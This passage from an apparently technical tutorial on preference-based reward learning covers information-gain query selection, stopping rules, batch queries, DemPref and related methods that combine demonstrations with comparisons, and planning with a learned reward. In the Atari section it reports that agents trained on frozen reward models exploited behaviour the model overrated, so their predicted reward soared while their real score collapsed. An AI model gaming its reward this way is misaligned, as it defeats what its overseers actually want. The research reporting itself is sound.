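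For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the information gain is 0, the lowest possible value. At the other extreme, suppose half the belief is on weightings under which people almost always choose the first trajectory, and half is on weightings under which they almost always choose the second. The program can't predict the answer, but the person can give it easily, so the gain is close to 1 bit.

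The formula needs no separate term favoring easy questions, because an answer that is mostly a guess gives little information about the person's reward. An easy question can also be uninformative, since the first term is small too if every plausible weighting leads to the same confident answer. Both this rule and volume removal need the probability of each answer under each sampled weighting, so they take about the same amount of computation.

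### The question about the cup

Suppose the person compares paths more reliably than in the earlier examples, with β = 10. The table gives scores for five questions under the belief (0.23, 0.39, 0.38). The fourth question compares the middle path with a slightly wider one (a = 0.6). The last three columns are in bits.

| Question | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
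|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or wide | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Direct or middle | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Middle or wide | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Middle or slightly wider | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Two identical paths | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, a hurried person almost never picks the wide path, a balanced one picks it 17 percent of the time and a careful one 83 percent. The belief-weighted average is 38 percent, which has an entropy of 0.96 bits. The person's own uncertainty is almost 0 if they are hurried and 0.65 bits if they are balanced or careful, so it averages 0.50 bits. The difference is 0.46 bits.

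Volume removal ranks the fourth question above the first, although the fourth question's answer provides only 0.02 bits of information. Choosing at random among the first three questions would yield 0.30 bits on average, and choosing the best of them yields about one and a half times as much.

The careful person now answers "wide", though about one time in six they would answer "direct" by mistake. The table shows the update after each answer, the detour a planner would choose under the mean weights, and that detour's value to the careful person. The most they could get is 1.048.

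| Answer | Hurried | Balanced | Careful | Planned width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.012 |
| Wide | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.047 |
| Direct, by mistake | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.968 |

The mistake makes the planned path worse than it was before the question, but it doesn't rule out the true weighting. Each "wide" answer multiplies the odds of careful against balanced by about 5, and each "direct" answer divides them by the same factor. One correct answer to the same question would cancel the mistake and nearly rule out the hurried weighting. The program would next ask for direct against middle instead, because with the hurried weighting at a probability of 0.37, that comparison is the most informative, worth 0.38 bits.

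If the starting belief had included the normaliser, the first three questions would be worth 0.47, 0.41 and 0.09 bits, in the same order. The rationality coefficient makes more difference, since at β = 5 the best question would be worth only 0.25 bits. A program that assumes β = 10 for a person whose β is 5 would overestimate how informative its questions are and change its belief too much after each answer. Bıyık and colleagues show how to treat β and δ as unknowns too, so the program chooses questions by their average information gain over the plausible values.

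### When to stop asking

Each question takes some of the person's time, and later ones usually add less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of question Q and stop as soon as the best remaining question has a negative score:

max over Q of [I(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

The proof relies on the information in different answers partly overlapping. On average, the program learns no more from a question after getting other answers than it would by asking that question now. So if even the best single question isn't worth asking now, a longer series of questions can't be worth asking either.

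Suppose the program asks a question about the cup only if the expected information gain is more than 0.1 bits. The first question, direct against wide, has an expected gain of 0.46 bits, so the program asks it. After the answer "wide", the best question is the same one, now with an expected gain of 0.21 bits, so the program asks it again. After a second "wide", no question has an expected gain above 0.06 bits, and the program stops.

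Repeating a question exposes a weakness in the choice model, which treats every answer as a new random draw. A real person would probably give the same answer and wonder why the robot was asking again. The cost can discourage repetition, since Bıyık and colleagues allow it to grow with the number of similar questions the person has already seen. But the designer has to express the cost in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert minutes into bits.

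The proof also covers only questions listed in advance, whereas the program chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. Suppose three rewards have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, people always answer correctly, and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best first question separates the likely reward from the other two and gains 0.47 bits on average, so the rule makes the program stop before asking anything. But one time in ten, the answer would rule out the likely reward, and a second question could then gain a full bit by separating the other two. Asking the first question, and the second only when needed, gains 0.57 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.55. Stopping therefore loses about 0.02 bits in this example, which shows that the rule isn't always optimal.

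Information about the weights isn't always useful for planning. After the first correct answer in the cup example, the planned path is worth 1.047 to the careful person. The second answer would raise this by only about 0.001, although the program calculates its information gain as 0.21 bits. Information gain includes all the uncertainty between the balanced and careful weightings, even when both lead to almost equally good paths.

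Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated people. They gave each question a cost, which was lower when the trajectories differed much more in one feature than in the others, because such a question may be easier to interpret. They set the base level of the cost with 100 simulated people and tested the rule on 100 others. In all four tasks, the rule stopped the questions when total information gained minus total cost was close to its maximum.

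### Simulated and human answers

The main experiments compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving on a highway, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past an obstacle with a Fetch robot arm. Each test used 100 simulated people with random weights. To save time, the program chose its questions from 500,000 random pairs with precomputed features. Bıyık and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones.

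Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on every task, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes answering these questions, especially early on. They followed the same choice formula that the program assumed, which is the most favourable case for a method that relies on predicting when people will guess.

The 2019 paper's results are less favorable to information gain, which led to only slightly fewer mistakes than random pairs. Its questions were clearly easier than those of volume removal, but that isn't much of an achievement, because volume removal favors pairs that are hard to tell apart.

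The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the physical Fetch arm. Each person first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method each question came from. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

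People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though the difference was significant only in driving and tossing, not on the physical Fetch arm. After the driving and tossing tasks, they watched one trajectory planned with each learned reward and significantly preferred the one whose reward was learned from information-gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers didn't ask for this preference on the Fetch arm because planning the trajectories would have taken too long.

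The study suggests that easier questions also led to a better reward, at least on the two simulated tasks. It didn't test random pairs, so it can't show how much active selection itself helps people. Ranking the features beforehand may have made the answers more consistent than those of someone who hasn't thought about the task.

Information-gain questions are easy to answer, but they may mislead people about what the robot has learned, according to 2021 work by Habibian and others that Bıyık and colleagues cite. A question meant to resolve the robot's remaining uncertainty can include a trajectory that looks plainly wrong to the person, who may conclude that the robot ignored their earlier answers.

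### Asking in batches

Choosing questions can itself waste a person's time. In another of Bıyık and colleagues' studies on the Fetch arm, volume removal took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh instead prepare ten questions at once and update the belief only after the person has answered all ten. If the goal is to learn what a group wants, several people can also answer at the same time.

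The ten highest-scoring questions may be near copies of one another. In the cup example, a program could fill a whole batch with slightly different versions of direct against wide. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore start with the 200 highest-scoring pairs out of 500,000 and look for ten that differ. They represent each pair by the difference between its two lists of features and compare four ways of choosing:

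| Method | How it fills the batch |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection | Takes the ten highest scores and ignores similarity |
| Medoids | Sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each |
| Boundary medoids | Does the same, but uses only the outermost pairs |
| Successive elimination | Finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain |

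Greedy selection and successive elimination have a proven limit on how many extra questions a batch can require. To guarantee removing 90 percent of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, a program that asks one question at a time needs at most 2.3 times as many questions as that strategy. With batches of ten, the limit is 23 times as many. The proof pessimistically assumes that nine of the ten questions in every batch remove nothing, so real batches should do much better.

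The guarantee also concerns volume, and a pair of identical trajectories removes as much volume as any other pair. Bıyık and colleagues therefore say that such bounds reveal little about how well the program learns the reward. The 2019 paper claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, but their later paper says that no such guarantee holds, because the value of a question can rise after certain answers, as it does in the example with three rewards.

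### Cheaper rules for neural networks

A neural network has too many parameters for a program to calculate the information gain directly, so programs use rougher measures of uncertainty. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists four rules from earlier work: uniform random sampling, ensemble disagreement, entropy and coverage, which favours a diverse set of questions. Its own method, which combines planning with reward learning, also prioritises segments with a high predicted reward.

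In *disagreement sampling*, which Christiano and colleagues used, each network in the ensemble predicts which trajectory in each candidate pair the person will prefer, and the program asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most. In *entropy sampling*, the program instead asks about the pair for which the predicted preference is closest to 50/50.

The difference between entropy and disagreement matters when two clips are nearly equal. If three networks all give the first clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, the entropy is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. If they give it probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but an answer would help show which network is right. For two-way questions, entropy sampling ranks pairs in the same order as volume removal, so it also gives identical clips the highest score.

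The three cup weightings can stand in for three networks. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.36 for both direct against wide and direct against middle. It is 0.10 for middle against wide, 0.09 for middle against slightly wider, and 0 for identical paths. Choosing by disagreement avoids the nearly worthless questions, but it can't separate the best from the second best, partly because it counts each network equally regardless of how well it fits the earlier answers.

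Disagreement within the ensemble can also be a poor guide to which comparisons to ask for. Networks trained on similar answers can all make the same mistake, and because they agree, the program has no reason to ask about it. They can also disagree strongly about bizarre clips that a competent robot would never produce. Questions about those clips use up answers without improving the reward where the robot needs it.

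Most of these methods choose from existing clips. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* also uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty, but it constructs new trajectories that would be informative to ask about. People label each trajectory instead of comparing two. For example, they can label a spill before the robot has caused one.

### When random pairs do as well

Active selection doesn't always help. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with random questions and found that disagreement sampling led to worse performance on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by their expected value of information.

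A better measure of uncertainty need not lead to better behaviour either, as the similar policies in Zhou and Biyik's tests suggest.

How much a program gains by choosing its questions depends on the pairs available. If most random pairs are predictable or impossible to judge, the program can ask for many fewer comparisons by avoiding them. In the cup example, two of the three pairs are fairly informative, so the best question is only one and a half times as good as a random one. A program that picks from a small random sample of clips also has few good options to choose from.

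A designer can find out whether active selection helps by training one reward model on chosen questions and another on the same number of random ones, then comparing how well they predict the answers to a separate set of random pairs. Testing on the chosen questions would be misleading because the program picked them for being hard to predict.

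## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Demonstrations are informative but unreliable, and each comparison shows only which trajectory is preferred. Methods that use both therefore tend to estimate the reward roughly from demonstrations, then refine the estimate with comparisons.

### DemPref, line by line

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The later version by Bıyık and colleagues runs as follows:

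1. Record one or more demonstrations ξᵢ.
2. Use them to set the starting belief b(w), with the shortcut that leaves out the normaliser and a rationality coefficient β_D for demonstrations.
3. Find the question Q with the highest information gain minus cost, I(Q) − c(Q).
4. If that difference is negative, stop and return the belief.
5. Otherwise, show the person the trajectories in Q and record the answer q.
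6. Multiply b(w) by P(q | Q, w), rescale it so that it adds up to 1, and go back to step 3.

The demonstrations are used only once, in step 2, and β_D controls how much they count. Bıyık and colleagues usually set it to 0.02. At that setting, if a demonstration's return is 10 points higher under one weighting than under another, the demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the first weighting by only exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

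The 2019 version chose its questions by volume removal and could also reuse the demonstration in them. In this option, called *iterated correction*, the person ranks the demonstration together with two new trajectories, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next question. Each question then includes at least one sensible trajectory, which helps when the program's own proposals are all poor. Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was bad. In a simulated lunar lander, the program learned as much from 10 questions with iterated correction as from about 20 without it when the demonstration was bad, and about 15 when it was good.

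### What each source adds in the cup example

The table compares the cup results from the last section, where the person first demonstrated the middle path, with what the program would have learned without that demonstration. The question again asks the person to choose between the direct and wide paths, with the same settings (β_D = 2 and β = 10). The last column gives the value of the planned path to the careful person.

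| Feedback | Hurried | Balanced | Careful | Value of planned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.993 |
| Demonstration | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.012 |
| "Wide" | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.047 |
| Demonstration, then "wide" | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.047 |
| "Direct", by mistake | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.937 |
| Demonstration, then "direct", by mistake | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.968 |

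The demonstration is evidence against the hurried weighting, but only the answer "wide" separates the other two. That answer determines the result almost entirely, and the program would have reached the same result without the demonstration. The demonstration is useful mainly if the person gives the wrong answer, because it then halves the damage.

Demonstrations are more useful than this example suggests, because it has only two features and three candidate rewards. With six or ten unknown weights, a demonstration can roughly narrow down all of them, whereas each comparison splits the candidate rewards along a single boundary.

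### Why demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting the demonstrations before the questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. Let D stand for the demonstrations, q₁, q₂, … for the answers to questions chosen with the demonstrations in hand, and q′₁, q′₂, … for the answers to questions chosen without them. The proof has one main line:

I(w; D) + I(w; q₁, q₂, … | D) ≥ I(w; D) + I(w; q′₁, q′₂, … | D)

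The left side is the total information when demonstrations come first. The right side is the total for the other order, because the information in a given set of answers and demonstrations doesn't depend on which the program processes first. Both sides contain the same I(w; D), so they differ only in the questions asked, and a program that has seen the demonstrations can choose better questions.

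In the cup example, suppose the person demonstrates the direct path instead of the middle one. With the normaliser included, the belief becomes 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, and the best question about the three paths compares direct with middle, which gives 0.46 bits. A program that asked its question before the demonstration would have compared direct with wide, which adds only 0.44 bits to this demonstration. If the person demonstrates either of the other two paths, both orders lead to the same question. Averaged over the demonstrations the person might give, asking after the demonstration instead of before it gains less than 0.01 bits.

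The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The person would give the same demonstration at either time. Someone who has watched 15 pairs of trajectories may have a clearer idea of what the arm can do and demonstrate the task better.
- The program doesn't choose what the person demonstrates. If it can ask for a demonstration from a particular starting point, demonstrations become a kind of question too, and a late one may be worth more than an early one.
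- The belief after the demonstrations is correct. With DemPref's shortcut, the program picks the best questions for a slightly wrong belief.
- The program picks the best series of questions. DemPref picks one question at a time, so the inequality is safe for a single question but doesn't follow for a longer series.

They also tested both orders, demonstration first and questions first, on four simulated tasks, with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 random rewards per task. Learning was consistently slightly better with the demonstration first. They used a single demonstration because with more, the two orders gave almost identical results. Leaving the demonstration out made a much larger difference, especially in the first few questions. A designer who forgets to collect a demonstration at the start can add one later without losing much.

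### How many questions a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how many questions a demonstration saves in three simulations, using the average cosine similarity between the learned weights and the true ones. The table shows how many questions the program needed without a demonstration to match what it had learned from one demonstration and 10 questions.

| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration | Questions saved |
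|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | 20 |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | 25 |
| Fetch arm | 20 | 10 |

These figures are rough. Each condition had only eight runs, and it is unclear how the researchers arrived at 30 and 35 when the paper describes runs of 25 questions.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three demonstrations were clearly better than one in Lunar Lander, but in Driver they were better only during the first 10 questions. On the Fetch arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which are harder to produce for an arm than for a car. DemPref multiplies the evidence from separate demonstrations, so an error they share compounds. If each demonstration makes the wrong weighting look twice as likely as the right one, three make it look eight times as likely, and later answers have to outweigh that error.

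### The study with 15 people

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Each person used both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person. People steered the arm with a keyboard. The program trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, and people watched the real arm carry out the policies in a scene different from the training scene.

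People judged that the DemPref arm did the task better and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. The wait of about 45 seconds for each question, or about 11 minutes over 15 questions, probably offset some of the benefit.

The arm trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly, and in many cases it didn't try to reach the goal. In several of these cases, the program had given too much weight to avoiding the block. This did no harm in the training scene, where the arm could reach the goal while staying well clear of the block. But in one test scene the block was closer, so the arm had to pass near it to approach the goal.

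For example, suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point, and passing the block subtracts 0.1 points in the training scene and 0.5 in the test scene. If the program overestimates the weight on the block by a factor of three, the penalties become 0.3 and 1.5. The arm still reaches for the goal in the training scene, but in the test scene it scores higher by staying where it is. Five demonstrations in the training scene would look the same under either weight.

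DemPref had much less of this problem, although its demonstration came from the same scene. Its questions could include trajectories that no sensible person would demonstrate, such as one that abandons the goal to stay away from the block. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes would also have helped the other system, and they don't claim to have tested which method works better with poor features. The study also had no group that used only comparisons, so it can't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

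### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

DemPref needs a list of features, but *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons for neural networks whose only input is the screen. It extended the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which had two weaknesses. An agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so people never judge them. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

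An expert game tester first recorded three to nine games of each title. The agent learned to imitate these recordings and then played by itself. An annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long. In some experiments, the program also paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one, which added 1,000 comparisons without any human work. The program fitted a reward model to all the comparisons, and the agent trained on it while the annotator compared another 6,300 pairs. Throughout training, a separate term in the agent's loss favoured the expert's actions.

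The table shows average scores for agents trained on 6,800 simulated answers plus the automatic comparisons, and for agents that had the same demonstrations and the true score. The last column describes how demonstrations changed the results compared with learning from answers alone.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True score | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Not significant |
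| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Not significant |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Harmful |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Large gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Large gain |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Not significant |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Large gain |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Large gain |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Possibly harmful |

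Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one game, gave a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set. In Enduro, the agent easily outplayed the demonstrator, so imitation hurt its performance.

The paper's results section reports that adding comparisons to imitation helped in every game except Private Eye, but its abstract reports an improvement in only seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse unless they included the automatic ones. The automatic comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout, where good players tunnel behind the wall of bricks but the demonstrator never did.

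When contractors answered the questions in place of the simulated labeller, the agents did better in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in most other games. The worse results were partly due to the contractors trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Demonstrations were a better way to show the agent where to explore.

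Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. No agent did significantly better this way, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose steeply while their actual score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. In the normal procedure, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, and the annotator marks it down. The new agents also had the demonstrations, but these didn't prevent the problem.

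### Putting everything into one likelihood

A reward model that is first fitted to demonstrations and then tuned on comparisons can lose what it learned from the demonstrations. Several methods instead fit the model to all the feedback together.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply the general theory. They treat each piece of feedback as a noisily rational choice cᵢ from a set of options Cᵢ, and they use a *grounding function* ψᵢ to turn each option into a trajectory. If the choices are independent given the reward, the probability of all the feedback is

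P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = Π exp(βᵢ R(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ R(ψᵢ(c)))

The product runs over the pieces of feedback, and each sum runs over the options c in Cᵢ. Comparisons and demonstrations are special cases, but the formula also covers behaviour that doesn't look like feedback. For example, if the person switches the arm off as it heads straight for the laptop, they have chosen to stop it there rather than let it continue, so the program learns that a motionless arm is better than the direct path.

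The same formula lets a program work out which type of feedback to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated grids with three features, where the program could request either a demonstration between two chosen points or a comparison. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, and comparisons later. After 10 requests, the mixture led to better behaviour in new grids than demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer requests than comparisons alone to reach that level. However, the simulated people never made mistakes. This favours demonstrations, since real people make more errors at the controls than when choosing between two clips.

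When the reward is a neural network, the difficulty is again computing the sum over all possible demonstrations. The methods below differ mainly in what they use instead of this sum.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) compare the person's trajectory only with slightly deformed copies of it. They train an ensemble of networks to score the original higher than the copies. The ensemble learns similarly from physical corrections, in which the person pushes the moving arm onto a better path. The method needs no list of features, and an optimiser turns the learned reward into a trajectory without trial and error, so a person can keep teaching while standing next to the robot. In a user study, people preferred it to imitation learning methods that also combine several kinds of feedback.

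Nearby copies make the method sensitive to small errors in the demonstration. Suppose the program compares the person's middle path, with a detour of 0.5, to copies with detours of 0.4 and 0.6. A balanced person would slightly prefer 0.4, and a careful one would slightly prefer 0.6. The reward that best fits the demonstration gives progress and clearance equal weight, which matches neither person. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* also objects that such copies don't show that the demonstration is better than trajectories far from it.

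*Adversarial imitation learning with preferences* (AILP; Taranovic and others, 2022) uses the agent's own behaviour as the alternative to the demonstrations. In adversarial imitation, one network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. AILP adds a loss for trajectory comparisons.

### LEOPARD

The 2025 paper also proposes a method of its own, LEOPARD, which turns all the feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done, and demonstrations of what not to do rank below it. A person can also rank the demonstrations among themselves, and each comparison is a ranking of two clips. For every trajectory τ that ranks above others, the loss contains −log P, where

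P = exp(β R(τ)) / [exp(β R(τ)) + Σ exp(β R(τ′))]

and the sum covers the trajectories τ′ that rank below τ. For a comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, it is the noisily rational choice formula with the agent's recorded attempts standing in for all possible trajectories. As the agent improves, these attempts become harder to beat, and the reward has to make finer distinctions.

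A total loss below log 2 is also a natural target, because every P is then above one half, and so every trajectory has a higher return than each one ranked below it. The program can therefore train the reward model until the loss settles. The loss of the baseline maximum-entropy method has no lower limit, so the researchers had to fix its amount of training in advance.

LEOPARD clearly beat both AILP and the usual approach of fitting demonstrations first and then comparisons on all four tasks tested: Half Cheetah, Ant, Lunar Lander and a simple cliff-walking game, with 16 runs per setting. With demonstrations alone, it did about as well as the other methods or better.

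No combination of feedback was best in every environment. Good demonstrations alone worked best on Lunar Lander and Ant, demonstrations with comparisons on Half Cheetah, and a mixture of all feedback types in the cliff game. The results were noisy, but demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well.

These tests suit LEOPARD in several ways. A program supplied all the feedback, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they had none of the errors a human demonstrator makes. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations that the other methods couldn't use. The researchers chose the amount of feedback by checking how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well.

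LEOPARD assumes that demonstrations are better than the agent's future attempts as well as its current ones, which is false if the agent surpasses the demonstrator. If the robot with the cup finds the detour of 0.6, which the careful person values at 1.048, the loss still ranks it below the demonstrated path, which is worth 1.04. That difference is trivial, but the assumption would be badly wrong in a game like Enduro, where the agent can far outplay the demonstrator. A designer could drop the demonstrations from the loss once people start to prefer the agent's attempts.

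### Dividing a fixed amount of human time

A demonstration is worth collecting if it takes less time than the questions it replaces. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration saved 10 to 25 questions. If each question involves a wait of 45 seconds, that saves 7 to 19 minutes, which is enough time for the demonstrator to practice with the controls first. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 answers an hour for short clips. At that rate, the same number of questions would take two minutes at most, so a demonstration with a long set-up might take longer than the questions.

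The case for demonstrations is much stronger in hard exploration problems. The recordings for the Atari games lasted 12 to 84 minutes per game, and giving 3,400 answers takes about four and a half hours. The worst game with demonstrations, automatic comparisons and 3,400 answers had a better relative score than the median game with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

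For a robot arm and an ordinary user, these results support collecting one careful demonstration, then comparisons. A second demonstration, if there is time for one, should use a different layout of the desk, because repeating the first would mostly reproduce its errors. An expert with good controls can reasonably give more demonstrations, as the LEOPARD results on Lunar Lander and Ant suggest. Someone who struggles with the joystick should stop at one, and the designer should give that demonstration little weight.

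Some of the comparisons should wait until the robot has begun to act on the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues collected only 500 of their 6,800 answers before the main training began, and their experiments with frozen reward models show what can happen when no more answers are collected. In a one-hour session, a designer might allow 10 minutes for practice and the demonstration, 30 for the first comparisons, and 20 for judging what the robot then does, though none of these studies tested that split. If the person's first few answers contradict the demonstration, it makes sense to move on to comparisons sooner.

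## Planning with the learned reward

A reward model can score a trajectory but can't produce one. To find a good one, a planner starts from the current state s₀ and looks for the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that maximise the predicted return

Σ r(ŝₜ, aₜ), with ŝ₀ = s₀ and ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

Here r is the learned reward, f is the dynamics model and ŝₜ is the predicted state after t steps. The sum runs over the planner's *horizon*, the H steps it looks ahead.

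The planner uses a dynamics model of what the arm can do and a separate reward that describes what the person wants. When a new answer changes the reward, the planner can use the new reward immediately, whereas a policy would need more training. A second person can also use the same dynamics model with their own reward.

### Trajectory optimisation on a Franka arm

A good controller makes an arm follow almost any smooth path closely, so a designer can often leave the motor commands to the controller and search over paths directly, which is called *trajectory optimisation*. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a seven-jointed Franka arm carrying tomatoes past an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of features for the arm's height above the table, its distance from the obstacle, the side on which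 it passes and its speed.

The weights come from hand-guided demonstrations, not comparisons. The arm carries out its own plan ξ_R, the person guides it along a trajectory ξ_H that they like better, and the program updates the weights:

w ← w + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The step size is α. The update resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, but it uses the features of one plan instead of the average over all possible trajectories, so the program never has to compute the normaliser.

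The program then plans in two stages. First, it represents the path by its start, its goal and one point in between, joined by a smooth curve, so it only has to choose the position of the middle point. It picks the position that maximises the person's reward plus two fixed terms, which favour short paths and penalise coming too close to the obstacle. Second, it divides the path into segments and chooses when the arm should reach the end of each one, which sets the speed without changing the path's shape.

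Avaei and colleagues separated the stages because optimising path and speed together has side effects. A reward for moving fast makes the path longer. A reward for being in a certain region makes the arm slow down there, because more of the trajectory's sampled points fall inside the region. The drawback is that the planner can't account for the speed and acceleration of individual joints.

In a user study, 14 people taught the arm preferences of their own choosing. They handled the arm for an average of 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied, and most accepted its plans for new scenes without correcting them. In a second test, with preferences that the researchers prescribed, the planned paths were on average closer to people's own demonstrations than decoy paths that broke one of the preferences. The study didn't include a rival method. Optimising the speed could take three minutes, so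 for the first test the researchers instead used the speed the person had shown most.

The planner sometimes fails when a learned preference conflicts with the task. If the person strongly prefers the arm to stay close to the obstacle, the highest-scoring path may briefly run into it. Raising the collision penalty helps, but beyond some point the penalty starts to override the preference. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) have the designer state the task's requirements as hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy, while the program learns only the optional preferences from comparisons. For example, a kitchen robot must set the table, but the person may also like it to leave the cupboards closed. They tested this only with simulated choices. In the cup example, a rule that the arm must never touch the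 laptop would be a hard constraint, and the width of the detour would be a preference.

### Model predictive control

Predictions get worse the further ahead the planner looks, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next one. *Model predictive control* limits the damage by planning again after every action or every few actions:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Search for a good sequence of actions over the next H steps.
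3. Carry out the first action, or the first few.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and go back to step 1.

If the arm sags a little under the weight of the cup, the next plan starts from where the arm actually is.

Step 2 is the hard part. An arm with seven motors and a horizon of 20 steps has 140 numbers to choose. One common search procedure is the *cross-entropy method*, which Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, use as follows:

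1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, which has a mean and a spread for each action.
2. Draw a set of sequences from it.
3. Predict the states that each sequence leads to and add up the learned rewards.
4. Keep the few sequences with the highest totals, called the *elites*.
5. Give the distribution the mean and variance of the elites, and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, use the mean of the elites as the plan.

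The cross-entropy method shares its name with the cross-entropy loss but serves a different purpose. It needs only the total reward of each sequence, not the slope of the reward, so it works with a weighted sum of features as well as with a neural network. It can average two separate good solutions into a bad one. If half the elites pass the laptop on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight over the laptop. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but a search with few rounds may stop before that happens.

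A planner that looks only a few steps ahead misses any reward beyond that horizon. It can also get stuck partway if the learned reward contains potential shaping. Adding an estimate of the return beyond the horizon, called a *value function*, helps with both problems.

### The cup's path

In the cup example, a plan is a single number, the width a of the detour. After the person has demonstrated the middle path and answered "wide", the mean weights are about 0.635 for progress and 0.765 for clearance, so the learned return of a path is

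0.788 + 0.918a − 0.814a²

Suppose the search starts with five evenly spaced widths from 0.1 to 0.9. The program would normally draw them at random, but even spacing makes the example easier to follow. The last column shows each path's true value to the careful person.

| Width | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.848 |
| 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 1.043 | 1.040 |
| 0.7 | 1.032 | 1.040 |
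| 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.976 |

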